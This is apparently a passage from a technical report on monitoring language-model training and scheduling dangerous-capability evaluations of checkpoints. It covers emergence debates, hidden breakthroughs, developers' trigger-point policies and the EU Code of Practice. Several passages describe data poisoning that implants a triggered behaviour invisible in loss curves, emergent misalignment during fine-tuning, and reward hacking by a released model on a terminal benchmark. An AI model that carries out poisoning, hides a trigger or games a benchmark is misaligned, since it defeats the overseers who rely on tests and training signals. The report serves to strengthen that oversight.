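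A progress measure is a quantity that improves smoothly before a sudden change in behaviour and is causally connected to it. Nanda and colleagues could define theirs only after reverse-engineering the trained network, and they had no way to predict when the change would come. The sum of the squared weights is a cruder signal, but it can be logged without that analysis and with almost no extra compute. It fell smoothly while the general method formed and more sharply during the clean-up.

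Frontier pre-training differs from this experiment because the model sees too much text to memorise most of it. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) points out that a model could still have fitted some patterns, such as addition, while it is far from learning the rest of the corpus. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on models' internal mechanisms, says it is unclear whether current methods for studying those mechanisms are enough to deal with the failures that behavioural tests handle badly. That doubt would also apply to progress measures for a dangerous ability in a large model.

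### Sudden learning of grammar

*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) examines BERT, an older language model that fills in missing words instead of predicting the next one. In each of three runs with different random seeds, the loss dropped steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. During the drop, some attention heads first began to focus on grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object, and then the model became much better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

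To locate such changes, the researchers looked for the point where a measurement f bends most sharply:

$$\text{break}(f,\Delta) = \arg\max_t\, \big[f(t+\Delta)-f(t)\big] - \big[f(t)-f(t-\Delta)\big]$$

Suppose a grammar score is 55% at step 20,000, 56% at step 25,000 and 70% at step 30,000. It gained 1 percentage point in the first interval and 14 in the second, so the bend at step 25,000 is 13 percentage points. For a quantity that falls, such as loss, an assessor has to reverse the sign. The formula always returns some step, even on a smooth curve with a little noise, so the assessor should check that the largest bend is much bigger than the others.

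The order of events suggested that the attention pattern made the grammatical ability possible. Chen and colleagues tested this by adding a penalty that discouraged heads from attending to grammatically related words. With a permanent penalty, the model never acquired the more complex grammatical abilities. A penalty for only the first 3,000 steps improved the model at first, but the advantage was no longer significant after longer training. Results were worst when the researchers changed the penalty during another abrupt transition, at around step 6,000. Changing the data or the optimizer during such a transition may therefore affect the outcome more than making the same change at another time.

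### The dispute over sudden abilities

The BERT experiment followed one size of model over time, while a related argument concerns sudden differences between models of different sizes. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so extrapolating from the smaller models would not predict it. If dangerous abilities emerge this way, a developer can't rely on small trial runs for warning.

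#### An effect of the scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. If a model has to produce L tokens and gets each one right with probability p, its chance of a perfect answer is about pᴸ. For a sum with a five-digit answer, a steady improvement looks like this:

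| Chance that each digit is right | Average number of wrong digits | Chance that all five are right |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.5 | 0.2% |
| 50% | 2.5 | 3% |
| 70% | 1.5 | 17% |
| 90% | 0.5 | 59% |

The number of wrong digits falls by one at each step, while the share of perfect answers stays near zero and then rises sharply. On a test of 100 questions, a model at the 30% level would probably score zero. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by the number of wrong tokens, the jumps became smooth improvements. With more test questions, even the small models scored above chance on exact answers. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, two all-or-nothing metrics accounted for more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities.

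The jumps still matter because some dangerous tasks are also all-or-nothing. A cyberattack with ten necessary steps, for example, fails if any step fails. A continuous score is better for forecasting, but an assessor still needs the exact score to know what the model can do now.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that averaging results from easy and hard questions can also create an apparent threshold, even if the model improves smoothly on each kind. According to the paper, a claim of emergence is stronger if the jump still appears when researchers change the metric, the subset of questions and the prompt, and if they can identify a mechanism behind it.

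Some jumps in ability remain when the metric changes. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, disputes that the claimed abilities disappear under other metrics, citing discontinuities in tasks including modular arithmetic and translation between French and English.

#### A threshold in the loss

Du and colleagues compared models by pre-training loss instead of size. They trained more than 30 models on the same kind of data and gave them 12 tests. On eight tests, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, which covered exam questions and school mathematics in English and Chinese, every model scored no better than guessing until its loss fell to about 2.2. Models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights followed nearly the same curve of score against loss.

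The threshold remained when the researchers measured the probability the model gave to the right answer on the exam questions. Another continuous measure, the Brier score, had been improving before the threshold. This score adds up the squared errors in the probabilities, so lower is better. Suppose a model always gives 70% to option A and 10% to each of the other three, and each option is right equally often. Its average Brier score is 1.02. If it gives each option 25%, the score falls to 0.75, although the model is no better at identifying the right answer. Smooth improvement on a continuous metric therefore doesn't always mean that the ability is growing.

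The threshold of 2.2 doesn't carry over to models with a different tokenizer or mixture of text. For models from the same developer trained on the same data, a threshold like this would help an assessor see which part of a falling loss curve needs the closest attention. But the developer would first have to find the threshold from a model that had already crossed it.

#### Chance differences between runs

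In one experiment in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. They repeated the training with 200 different random seeds for each model size. At many sizes, the runs fell into two groups, one that had learned a method that worked on longer numbers and one that mostly failed. The share of successful runs rose gradually as the models got larger.

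Most researchers train only one model of each size. If the chance of success rises from 10% to 30%, 60% and 90% over four sizes, a single series of models might show a jump at any of them. Another series trained with the same data and settings could show it at a different size.

The experiments with larger models are less direct because full training runs cost too much to repeat. Zhao and colleagues reset the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5 models and retrained them from 80 random starts. When 10% of the training data came from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the runs of the model with half a billion weights fell into two groups. One group scored near zero because it had not learned to answer in the required format, and the other scored at least 25%, the level expected from guessing. The model with 1.5 billion weights scored at least 25% from every start.

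The groups still appeared when the researchers measured loss on the examination answers instead of accuracy, so scoring by accuracy did not create them. But the ordinary training losses of the same 80 runs formed a single smooth cluster. Two runs can therefore have nearly the same training loss when only one has learned a particular skill.

This is in tension with Du and colleagues' finding that models with equal loss perform equally well. Both could be right if chance matters mainly near the threshold. Zhao and colleagues also suggest that part of the sudden improvement on MMLU comes from learning the multiple-choice format. If so, the threshold Du and colleagues found on examination questions may partly reflect learning the format rather than the subjects. That would not explain the threshold in school mathematics, where the answers are open-ended.

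The absence of a dangerous ability in a small model is weak evidence that a large one lacks it too, even if their loss curves match. Several small models trained with different seeds would be better evidence, because an assessor could use them to estimate how likely the ability is to appear.

### What the average loss hides

The induction-head bump is visible because repetition affects so much text. Olsson and colleagues remark that many behaviours people care about, such as the emergence of arithmetic, would be "microscopic on the loss curve". The arithmetic is simple. If the loss changes by 5 nats on one token in a million, the mean changes by

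$$5 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} = 0.000005$$

Ordinary variation between steps is about 0.01, which is 2,000 times the size of the change. Averaging over many steps reduces this noise only in proportion to the square root of the number of steps, so bringing it down to the size of the change would take 4 million steps, several times as many as the longest K2-Horizon run contains. The same change would be obvious on a test set made up entirely of the affected tokens.

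#### Poisoned documents

Data poisoning can change what a model learns without visibly changing its loss curve. Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported in 2025 that about 250 poisoned documents can implant a behaviour in a language model. Suppose someone scatters 250 documents of 1,000 tokens each through a run of 1.1 million steps with 20 million tokens per batch, about the size of the K2-Horizon team's four longest runs. At most one step in 4,400 would contain a poisoned document. If the model's loss on that document is 5 nats higher than on ordinary text, the loss for that step rises by 0.00025 nats, a fortieth of the usual noise.

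Held-out loss wouldn't reveal the behaviour either, because ordinary text doesn't contain the trigger. Someone who knew the trigger could see the change by measuring the loss on the planted response before and after. Without that knowledge, an assessor has to search the training data for the documents or the model for the behaviour.

#### Many small breakthroughs

The same dilution may hide much of a model's ordinary learning. If a model acquired a thousand skills at different times, and each lowered the average loss by 0.001 nats within a few steps, the curve would show a smooth fall of one nat.

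Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, found evidence of this in a model with 9 million weights that learned to add three-digit numbers. They first grouped the output digits by the shape of their individual loss curves. This separated the digits by position fairly well but did not isolate those that needed a carry, since even in the group with the highest share of carries, only about half of the digits needed one.

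They then divided each loss change among directions in the space of weights. To a first approximation, the part that belongs to a direction b is

$$\langle b, \nabla L(x;\theta_t)\rangle \,\langle b, \theta_{t+1}-\theta_t\rangle$$

This is the slope of the loss on token x in that direction, multiplied by how far the weights moved along it. The full method adds a correction for curvature. Grouping the digits by these partial losses produced groups in which up to 97% of the digits needed a carry. About a third of the groups improved abruptly after the average loss had levelled off. Grouping by ordinary loss curves showed no such late improvements.

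Kangaslahti and colleagues got similar results with a 40-million-weight model trained on Wikipedia, where some groups matched grammatical constructions. The method needs very frequent checkpoints (they measured the addition model every 20 steps), and its curvature calculations take a lot of compute for large models. A developer can get some of the benefit with much less compute by keeping a fixed collection of texts, sorted by kind, and recording the loss on every token at each checkpoint.

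### Measuring complexity with the learning coefficient

The loss of a token can show that a model has changed only if someone thought to include that kind of text. The local learning coefficient does not depend on guessing what the model will learn. It describes how many slightly different settings of the weights would work almost as well as the current ones. If V is the volume of nearby settings whose loss is within ε of the current minimum, then for small ε, leaving aside a possible logarithmic factor,

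$$V(\varepsilon) \propto \varepsilon^{\lambda}$$

and λ is the coefficient. Take a model with two weights and a loss of x² + y². The settings within ε of the minimum form a disc with an area proportional to ε, so λ is 1. If the loss is x² and the second weight doesn't matter, they form a strip with a width proportional to √ε, and λ is ½. A lower value means that more of the weights are free to vary, so the model is effectively simpler. In practice, researchers estimate λ by letting the weights wander randomly around a checkpoint and measuring how much the loss rises on average.

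*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) describes how Hoogland and colleagues used the coefficient to divide the training of a small language model into five stages. The model first learned common pairs of tokens, then longer patterns. Heads that look at the previous token began to form in the third stage, and induction heads followed in the fourth. This order fits the mechanism, because an induction head depends on an earlier head that looks at the previous token. The researchers could not determine what had mainly changed in the fifth stage, which shows the method's limits.

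An assessor could use the coefficient to choose which checkpoints to examine, but would still have to find out what the model learned between them. It is also uncertain how well the estimate would work on a frontier model, where the random wandering involves hundreds of billions of weights.

### Misalignment that appears during fine-tuning

Abrupt changes in values or conduct would matter more to safety than abrupt changes in grammar. The closest experimental case is emergent misalignment, in which a developer fine-tunes a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, and the model then behaves badly on unrelated questions. (Reward hacking can also lead to misalignment, as the section on reinforcement learning discusses.)

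*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tracked insecure-coding skill and broad misalignment through fine-tuning runs of 40 steps, with a checkpoint every 5 steps. On average, models had learned 93% of the skill before any broad misalignment appeared. Of seven combinations of model and random seed that became misaligned, five had an earlier checkpoint with at least 90% of the skill and no misalignment. A check with medical data gave similar results.

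Someone who watched only task performance would have seen it level off and had no reason to look further. The measurements were five steps apart, an eighth of the run, so they can't show whether misalignment appeared in one step or built up over several.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules to avoid the misalignment. They found no well-trained run that was better aligned than others with similar or higher loss. This is compatible with the success of early stopping, which accepts a slightly worse result on the task. The model's internal activity on a test question before fine-tuning also partly predicted how misaligned its answer would be afterwards.

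The general telemetry seems to be of little use here. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), researchers repeatedly made models misaligned and then aligned again by fine-tuning. The gradient norm and the direction of the weight updates sometimes changed, but these changes did not reliably coincide with changes in behaviour. The results also cast doubt on how deep the misalignment goes. At first, a few good examples seemed to remove it almost immediately, and the researchers suspect that surface features of the data and the choice of test questions explain part of the effect. Both explanations are reasons for an assessor to ask the model varied questions at several checkpoints during fine-tuning, and not to infer its alignment from the loss.

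### Checking an unexplained event

An unexplained bend in a curve or jump in a test score may come from a passing instability, lasting damage or something the model learned. The following checks help tell these apart.

| Check | Passing instability | Lasting damage | Learned change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later checkpoints | Return to the earlier level | Stay worse | Keep the new behaviour |
| A continuous metric | Brief disturbance | Lasting fall | Clear bend that remains |
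| Loss on separate kinds of text | Rises on most, then recovers | Stays higher on most | Falls on some, and may rise on a few |
| Replay with different batches | Often disappears | Often disappears | Usually returns at about the same point |
| A new random seed | Comes at another time or not at all | Comes at another time or not at all | Usually returns, though some runs may miss it |

The assessor should first compare the date of the event with the log of changes to data, code, settings and tests. This takes minutes and may be enough. If the event coincides with a new data mixture, the assessor still has to test checkpoints from before and after it on the same text, because the new data may also have taught the model something.

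Persistence alone is weak evidence that a change reflects learning, since the MIST models' jumps in loss also persisted. A sudden change that reverses may not show up in the loss curve, as with the temporary fall in the 3.7-billion-weight K2-Horizon model's test scores. Evidence is stronger when several continuous measurements shift together. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) bases its case on simultaneous breaks in measures that include word length and vocabulary.

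The evidence for the seed test comes partly from *PolyPythias* (2025), which compared fifty pre-training runs. The main phases of learning came at about the same time across seeds, and most linguistic information appeared between steps 1,000 and 10,000. Unstable runs stood out as exceptions. Because of the chance differences that Zhao and colleagues found, a single new run without the event doesn't prove that the original event was an instability.

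The compute needed for that test depends on when the event happened. The first five billion tokens are about 0.02% of a 22-trillion-token run, so a developer can repeat them with several seeds. To repeat a change from the middle, the developer would have to rerun half the training each time, so small models are the only realistic substitute.

#### The induction-head bump

The induction-head bump passes these checks. It did not coincide with a scheduled change in the learning rate, warm-up or weight decay, and the models kept their improved use of context until the end of training. The measurement is a difference between losses, with no pass/fail threshold that could create a jump, and other token positions gave the same result. The bump also appeared in models of many sizes and, for some small models, on a second dataset, which is a harder test than a new seed.

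Comparing predictions on different kinds of text gives the most specific evidence. Olsson and colleagues compared predictions for the opening of a Harry Potter novel from before and after the change. The model became much better at completing "Dursleys" when the name came up again, but worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then. General damage would not affect tokens differently depending on whether they repeat an earlier pattern, and general improvement would not make the model worse at predicting "Potter".

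In OPEN-1B, the same bump would be harder to interpret. At 4.7 million tokens per step, the window would run from about step 530 to step 1,060, and the learning rate peaked at step 667. A bend in the curve there could come from an instability or from a change in what the model had learned. To tell which, the assessor would need closely spaced checkpoints from that stretch to score each attention head on repeated random tokens, as Olsson and colleagues did. If nobody saved them, the assessor could rerun the first 1,100 steps, about 1.4% of the original training.

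Missing early checkpoints are a common obstacle. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) found that the Pythia models learned word forms in three phases, and that the first turning point came before 100 million tokens. OLMo 3 seemed to follow the same course, but its developers had released no checkpoints from around that point, so the researchers could not observe the start of learning.

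## Deciding when to evaluate checkpoints

Safety testing can have gaps like the one in OLMo 3's released checkpoints if the developer doesn't decide beforehand when to test the unfinished model. A trigger point is a condition set in advance, such as a date or an amount of compute, at which the developer must evaluate the model. A dangerous ability can develop unnoticed between trigger points that are too far apart, but evaluators may have to rush if the points are too close together.

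### Effective compute

Early safety policies from the large developers mostly set trigger points in effective compute, which is training compute C multiplied by the efficiency gain g over a reference model:

$$C_{\text{eff}} = g \times C$$

Suppose a developer has thoroughly evaluated its last model and plans a new run with 30 times the compute. Its methods have also improved, so it needs only a third as much compute to get the same result. Effective compute then rises by a factor of 30 × 3, or 90. If the developer evaluates after every r-fold increase in effective compute, it will have done ln 90 / ln r evaluations, rounded down, by the end of the run.

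| Step | Evaluations, as multiples of the old model's effective compute | Share of the run completed at each |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 | 2%, 4%, 9%, 18%, 36%, 71% |
| 4-fold | 4, 16, 64 | 4%, 18%, 71% |
| 6-fold | 6, 36 | 7%, 40% |

The last column assumes that the cluster runs at constant speed, so effective compute grows by the same amount each day. Most of the evaluations then come early in the run. Going from four-fold to two-fold steps doubles the number of evaluations, but in this example the last one before the end still comes 71% of the way through the run.

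The gap between evaluations is widest when a run ends exactly on a trigger point. With four-fold steps, the last three-quarters of the run's compute is then spent between the final two evaluations. That share is half with two-fold steps and five-sixths with six-fold steps. In a 100-day run, a four-fold rule can mean one test on day 25 and the next on day 100. An assessor should therefore convert a developer's ratio into days before deciding how reassuring it is.

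### Estimating the efficiency gain

The training log records how much compute a run has used, but the developer has to infer the efficiency gain from better training techniques. Anthropic (2023) defined effective compute as roughly the compute a model would have needed without improvements in those techniques, and proposed tracking it through measures such as loss on a test set. Under Anthropic's more exact definition of May 2025, a K-fold increase in effective compute meant that a pretrained model had improved on relevant tasks as much as the baseline model would have with K times the compute.

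Suppose the old method follows the scaling law fitted earlier, L = 2.15 + 1.25 C^(−0.222), which gives a loss of 2.60 at 100 units of compute. A model trained with the new method on 100 units finishes at 2.50. The old method would have needed about 310 units to reach that loss, so the new method multiplies effective compute by about 3.1. If chance shifted the new model's loss by 0.01 in either direction, the estimate could be from 2.7 to 3.5. At 10,000 units, where the curve is flatter, the same shift would change the estimate of effective compute by roughly 30%.

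The choice of what counts as an efficiency gain can matter more than this noise. Patel and Han report a 3.7-fold gain from better models and methods and a 12-fold gain from better data, which make about 44-fold if the two multiply. A developer that counted only the first gain would not have reached a four-fold trigger, while one that counted both would have passed two.

The choice of test text also affects when an evaluation is triggered. Anthropic planned to use a weighted mixture of datasets relevant to dangerous abilities, such as coding and science. Suppose a new method gives a two-fold gain in effective compute when measured on general text and a six-fold gain when measured on code. With equal weights, the geometric mean is a 3.5-fold gain, which is below a four-fold trigger. Putting three-quarters of the weight on code raises it to 4.6-fold, which is above the trigger. Anthropic called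 measuring effective compute an open research question and said that it might switch to another metric.

An unfinished model looks worse while the learning rate is still high, so effective compute estimated from its loss lags for much of the run and catches up as the learning rate falls. A developer that waited for the measured value might pass two evaluation triggers within days of each other at the end of the run. It is safer to schedule tests by planned compute, multiplied by an efficiency gain estimated from small runs, and to use the measured loss only to bring a test forward.

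### How the rules changed

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic committed to testing for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run. It would also test every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. If a test showed warning signs and the necessary protections were not ready, Anthropic would pause training. If a model had already passed the danger level, the company would lock down the weights at once and its executives would decide whether to delete them. For more dangerous levels, Anthropic suggested that testing after every twofold increase might be appropriate.

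OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for evaluations at every two-fold increase in effective compute and after major algorithmic breakthroughs. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for evaluations at every six-fold increase and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Intervals ranging from two-fold to six-fold seem to reflect judgement more than measurement.

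Anthropic soon found its own schedule too tight. According to its October 2024 review of the policy's first year, available on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026), one round of evaluations finished three days after the three-month deadline because teams were still improving their elicitation (the prompting and fine-tuning that bring out what a model can do). Some evaluations lacked basic techniques such as letting the model reason before it answers. Anthropic lengthened the interval to six months' worth of accumulated improvements and kept the four-fold step. According to its changelog, the three-month interval had led teams to put frequent testing ahead of thorough testing.

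Anthropic's May 2025 policy used a quick preliminary assessment to determine whether a model was notably more capable than the last one to undergo a full assessment. If it was, the full assessment and the resulting decision were ideally to take no more than about a month. If a model fell just below a threshold, the official responsible for the policy could limit further training to less than the usual four-fold increase.

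#### The EU Code of Practice

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes company frameworks like the RSP as a foundation for later regulation, including the EU AI Act. The Act places extra duties on the developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, and a Code of Practice describes one way to meet them.

The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) called for assessments at milestones where a model might become significantly more capable. Its example was an assessment at every two- to four-fold increase in effective compute, with wider spacing early in training and closer spacing later. Milestones set at a constant ratio would instead fall more days apart as training went on. The draft also called for extra evidence if earlier results suggested that the model might reach a high tier of risk before the next milestone.

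The final version contains no such figure. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists possible bases for trigger points: time, training compute, development stages, user access, inference compute (the compute a model uses to answer) and affordances, such as the tools a model can use. Developers choose their own trigger points, then describe and justify them in a safety framework. The tests at these points can be light and automated, and need not meet the Code's full standards for evaluations. Depending on the results, the developer broadens the assessment or carries out a full one. Whatever the results, it must complete a full assessment before putting the model on the market.

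The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the Code, published on 10 July 2025, as a voluntary but adequate way to demonstrate compliance. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it, and xAI has signed the safety and security chapter. The Code doesn't set a number for the trigger points, so a developer can fit its evaluation schedule to the run, but it can also choose a lax one. The developer's justification for its trigger points therefore deserves as much attention as the trigger points. The EU's AI Office can read that justification, because signatories give the office unredacted access to their frameworks within five business days of confirming them. Each update needs a version number, a date and an explanation, so the office can also see whether a developer moved a trigger point during a run.

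#### The current company policies

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in force since 8 July 2026, has no effective-compute step. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its publicly deployed models and any internal ones that it considers significantly riskier than those in earlier reports. Between reports, it publishes a separate analysis in two cases:

- It releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than any whose relevant risks it has publicly analysed.
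- It determines that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any it has publicly analysed. It then has 30 days to publish.

Both cases depend on deployment, even if only internal, so the policy does not require a test at any particular point in pre-training. Anthropic may still run such tests, and as a signatory of the Code it has agreed to define trigger points. It says it handles legal requirements beyond the policy in separate documents, so an assessor should ask for those too.

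Google DeepMind's February 2025 revision dropped the six-fold figure and referred to evaluating its most powerful models regularly. OpenAI's April 2025 revision focused on deployments, including some agents that only its staff would use. Companies revise these documents often (Anthropic's had nine versions in under three years), so an assessor should check the version in force when the run began.

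### Waiting for results

A model usually keeps training while evaluators work on a checkpoint. Anthropic allowed for this in 2023 with a safety buffer. It designed its tests to give a warning when a model was still six-fold below the capability level of concern, measured in effective compute, and it ran them at every four-fold increase in effective compute.

In the worst case, a model is just below the warning level at one test. By the next it has four times the effective compute, which leaves a factor of 6/4, or 1.5, before the level of concern. If b is the buffer, r the step and t the day on which the later test starts, a run at constant speed gives the evaluators

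$$d = t\left(\frac{b}{r} - 1\right)$$

days to report. A test that starts on day 60 can take 30 days. One that starts on day 20 can take only 10, so a month-long evaluation would finish too late. With two-fold steps, the evaluators would have 40 days from day 20. Frequent tests are therefore useful even if each takes a month, although the evaluators may have to start the next before they finish the last.

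The formula is better for comparing schedules than for guaranteeing safety, because nobody knows how large the buffer really is. In its review, Anthropic admitted that the evaluations in one domain had not been designed to establish a six-fold buffer, and that it could not confidently predict one with its techniques. The company relied on observation and rough predictions, and later replaced the fixed buffer with informal forecasts.

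A developer can avoid the race by pausing training, but a month's pause would lengthen a 56-day run like Olmo 3's by more than half. Most developers will probably keep training. This seems defensible during pre-training if few people can access the weights, since the model only predicts text. It is harder to defend once the model uses tools in reinforcement learning.

### What frequent testing costs

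Tests take less compute than one might expect. Anthropic's 2023 method included spending 1% of compute on elicitation. Suppose each evaluation uses 1% of the compute spent up to that point in the run. With four-fold steps, the total is

$$1\% \times \left(1 + \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{16} + \dots\right) \approx 1.3\%$$

of the run's compute. With two-fold steps it is 2%, and with a test at every 25% increase it is 5%. These figures leave out the tests themselves, which can also be expensive if the model works on long tasks.

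Expert time is the tighter limit, because a thorough evaluation of biological risks, for example, needs specialists to design tasks and judge answers, and they can't do this every week. The usual solution is to run automated tests often and call in the specialists when the results are concerning. In 2023, Anthropic described a staged process like this, starting with a simple multiple-choice test.

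A quick test used to decide when to run a full evaluation has to give an early warning. If its threshold is as high as the full evaluation's, weak prompting can hide the ability and prevent the full evaluation from being run. The developer can calibrate the quick test on earlier models that have already been fully evaluated, and should set the threshold low enough to produce some false alarms. It also needs to run a few full evaluations regardless of the quick results, to find out what the quick test misses.

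### Choosing the trigger

| Trigger | Good at catching | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed ratio of effective compute | Growth from larger runs and better pre-training | Changes late in a long run; gains made after pre-training |
| Calendar interval | Gradual improvements in prompts, tools and fine-tuning | Rapid progress between two dates |
| Development stage | Effects of new data, objectives or access | Changes within a long stage |
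| Loss level | A run that beats its forecast | Abilities that loss does not register |
| Anomaly | Damage and abrupt changes | Anything that leaves the logs smooth |

Unlike a fixed compute threshold, one set as a ratio at least rises as frontier models use more compute. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs who drafted the chapter say that only a handful of models had passed this threshold when the Act became law, but that estimates point to hundreds within a few years. They had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 developers.

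Calendar intervals are easy to verify, but how much they cover depends on the pace of progress. In a footnote, Anthropic gives the example of compute and algorithmic efficiency each growing three-fold in a period, which makes a nine-fold increase in effective compute. If progress were twice as fast, the increase would be 81-fold. If the period is a year, a six-month interval covers a three-fold increase at the slower pace and a nine-fold increase at the faster one. At the faster pace, a developer that tests every six months would increase effective compute more between tests than under any of the early compute rules, without changing its schedule.

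Loss levels are closely related to effective compute, since developers estimate one from the other. Under the scaling law above, successive four-fold steps from 100 units correspond to losses of 2.48, 2.39 and 2.33. A developer can write these values into its plan and have software compare them with the held-out loss at every checkpoint. If a new method works better than expected, the test comes earlier without anyone having to estimate the gain. The held-out text has to stay the same, or a change like the K2-Horizon flagship's new data mixture could push the loss back above a trigger. A loss level used this way only schedules a test, so it needs less justification than a limit on log-perplexity, which would stop training.

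Development stages are useful times to evaluate checkpoints because a developer deliberately changes something at each one. Merging is a stage that is easily overlooked. Averaging specialist models into one, as the K2 team did, takes almost no compute but produces weights that nobody has tested. OpenAI's September 2026 proposal for a safety case before a frontier reinforcement-learning run continues would also tie an assessment to a stage.

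Developers should test checkpoints after anomalies as well as on a schedule. The scheduled tests are needed because planted documents and the early progress in grokking may not disturb the loss curve. But a schedule based only on ratios would probably have missed the temporary fall in test scores of the 3.7-billion-parameter K2-Horizon model. Developers should define anomalies in advance, for instance as a spike that lasts more than 50 steps or a held-out loss far enough below forecast to imply twice the planned effective compute. Otherwise engineers have to decide during a problem whether it is worth a delay.

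### Reinforcement learning and inference compute

Rules based on compute work best when most new abilities come from pre-training. If Olmo 3's whole cluster was in use throughout, the nine days of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning raised total compute by about a fifth, so a rule requiring a test each time compute doubles would not have required any tests in that time.

A trigger based on effective compute, measured through loss, would have treated GPT-4o and the more capable o1 as nearly the same model. Anthropic's May 2025 policy defined effective compute for pretrained models and used the six-month rule to cover improvements made after pretraining, because the company had no metric for their effect.

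One remedy is to count reinforcement-learning compute separately. The developer tests the model before this stage, again at, say, 1% of the planned compute, and then each time the compute used doubles (2%, 4%, 8%, 16%, 32% and 64%). More than a third of the stage still remains after the 64% test, so it would help to set a maximum number of days between tests. A model can learn very different things from the same amount of compute, depending on the tasks, so introducing a new type of training environment should also trigger a test.

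More inference compute can make a model more capable without changing its weights, so measures of training compute miss the change. A model that fails a task within 10,000 tokens may succeed with a million, or when its operator runs a hundred copies and keeps the best answer. The final Code lets developers set trigger points for inference compute, such as a ten-fold increase in the output allowed per task. Evaluators can also test with more inference compute than users will get, so that the results stay useful for longer. If a model has only been tested with short answers, even a recent test is weak evidence of what it can do with long ones.

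### An example schedule

Since each type of trigger misses something, a sensible plan combines several. For an invented run with 100 days of pre-training and 20 days of reinforcement learning, it might look like this:

| When | What the developer does |
|---|---|
| Before day 1 | Builds the tests and tries them on the previous model |
| Days 6, 12, 25 and 50 | Runs automated tests |
| Days 60, 70, 80 and 90 | Runs automated tests |
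| Day 100, before reinforcement learning | Starts a full evaluation |
| At each doubling of reinforcement-learning compute, and at least every three days | Runs automated tests and samples transcripts |
| Before staff use, access to new tools, or release | Completes a full evaluation |
| Within two days of a predefined anomaly | Tests the nearest checkpoints before and after it |

The first row follows the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which called for tested evaluations and informed evaluators before the final training run began. If a test still has faults on day 25, fixing them may take until day 50.

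The two-fold spacing stops on day 50 because the next doubling would come only at the end of pre-training. After that, automated tests run at least every ten days. The longest gap between tests is the 25 days before day 50. A developer that expects its model to approach a danger level sooner should start testing every ten days earlier. It may also have to wait for the full evaluation's results before starting reinforcement learning, so the plan should leave time for that.

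The schedule is useful as evidence only if the developer can't adjust it to the results. The developer can file a hash of the plan before day 1, then log each test's start date and checkpoint, with a reason for any delay. An assessor can accept a short delay like Anthropic's three-day overrun if the explanation is sound. A series of delays just before the most important tests would be harder to accept.

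The engineers who manage storage also need to know the plan. A rotation system like the K2 team's could delete the checkpoint from a trigger point before the evaluators load it, so someone has to mark these checkpoints for keeping, along with those on either side of an anomaly.

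## Testing a checkpoint and interpreting the result

A checkpoint's test score usually understates what the finished model will be able to do, and often what the checkpoint can already do. At the end of mid-training, the K2-Horizon flagship solved 37.8% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work in a live terminal session. It solved 46.1% after reinforcement learning and 70.2% in its released form, though a few of the released model's passes involved reward hacking, which the next section covers. An evaluator who used the first score as a forecast would have planned for a model that solves about half as many tasks as the released one.

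### Why an unfinished model looks weak

Part of the shortfall comes from a learning rate that has not yet come down, as in most of the K2-Horizon pre-training runs. Large updates keep overshooting good weight values, so the scores also fluctuate from one checkpoint to the next.

An unfinished model may also be able to do a task but not to present the answer correctly. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, warns that a benchmark may be uninformative before fine-tuning. The K2 team ran Terminal-Bench with software that rejects any response not in a particular format. *K2-Horizon* counts these rejections separately and reports 1.49 per attempt at the end of mid-training, 3.26 after reinforcement learning and 0.11 in the released model. Reinforcement learning raised the pass rate even though the model broke the format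 more often.

The model's habits also affect the result. In 12.9% of attempts at the end of mid-training, the model sent interrupt or exit commands for at least five turns in a row. Reinforcement learning barely changed this figure, but fine-tuning brought it below 1%. In the fine-tuning examples for this software, the model waited in 70.1% of the turns that followed unchanged output. It waited in none of the 446 such turns in a sample of late mid-training data.

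The remaining cause is limited elicitation. Evaluators often have less time with a checkpoint than with a release candidate, so they use rougher prompts, fewer tools and tighter limits on output.

### Averaging checkpoints or running a short decay

Evaluators should deal with the learning rate first, because it affects every test. They can either lower the rate on a copy of the model and train it a little further, or average the weights of several recent checkpoints:

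$$\hat\theta_T = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=0}^{N-1}\theta_{T-i}$$

Training carries on from the latest real checkpoint, and the evaluators use the average only for testing. To see why this works, take four checkpoints and call the changes between them u₁, u₂ and u₃. Their average is

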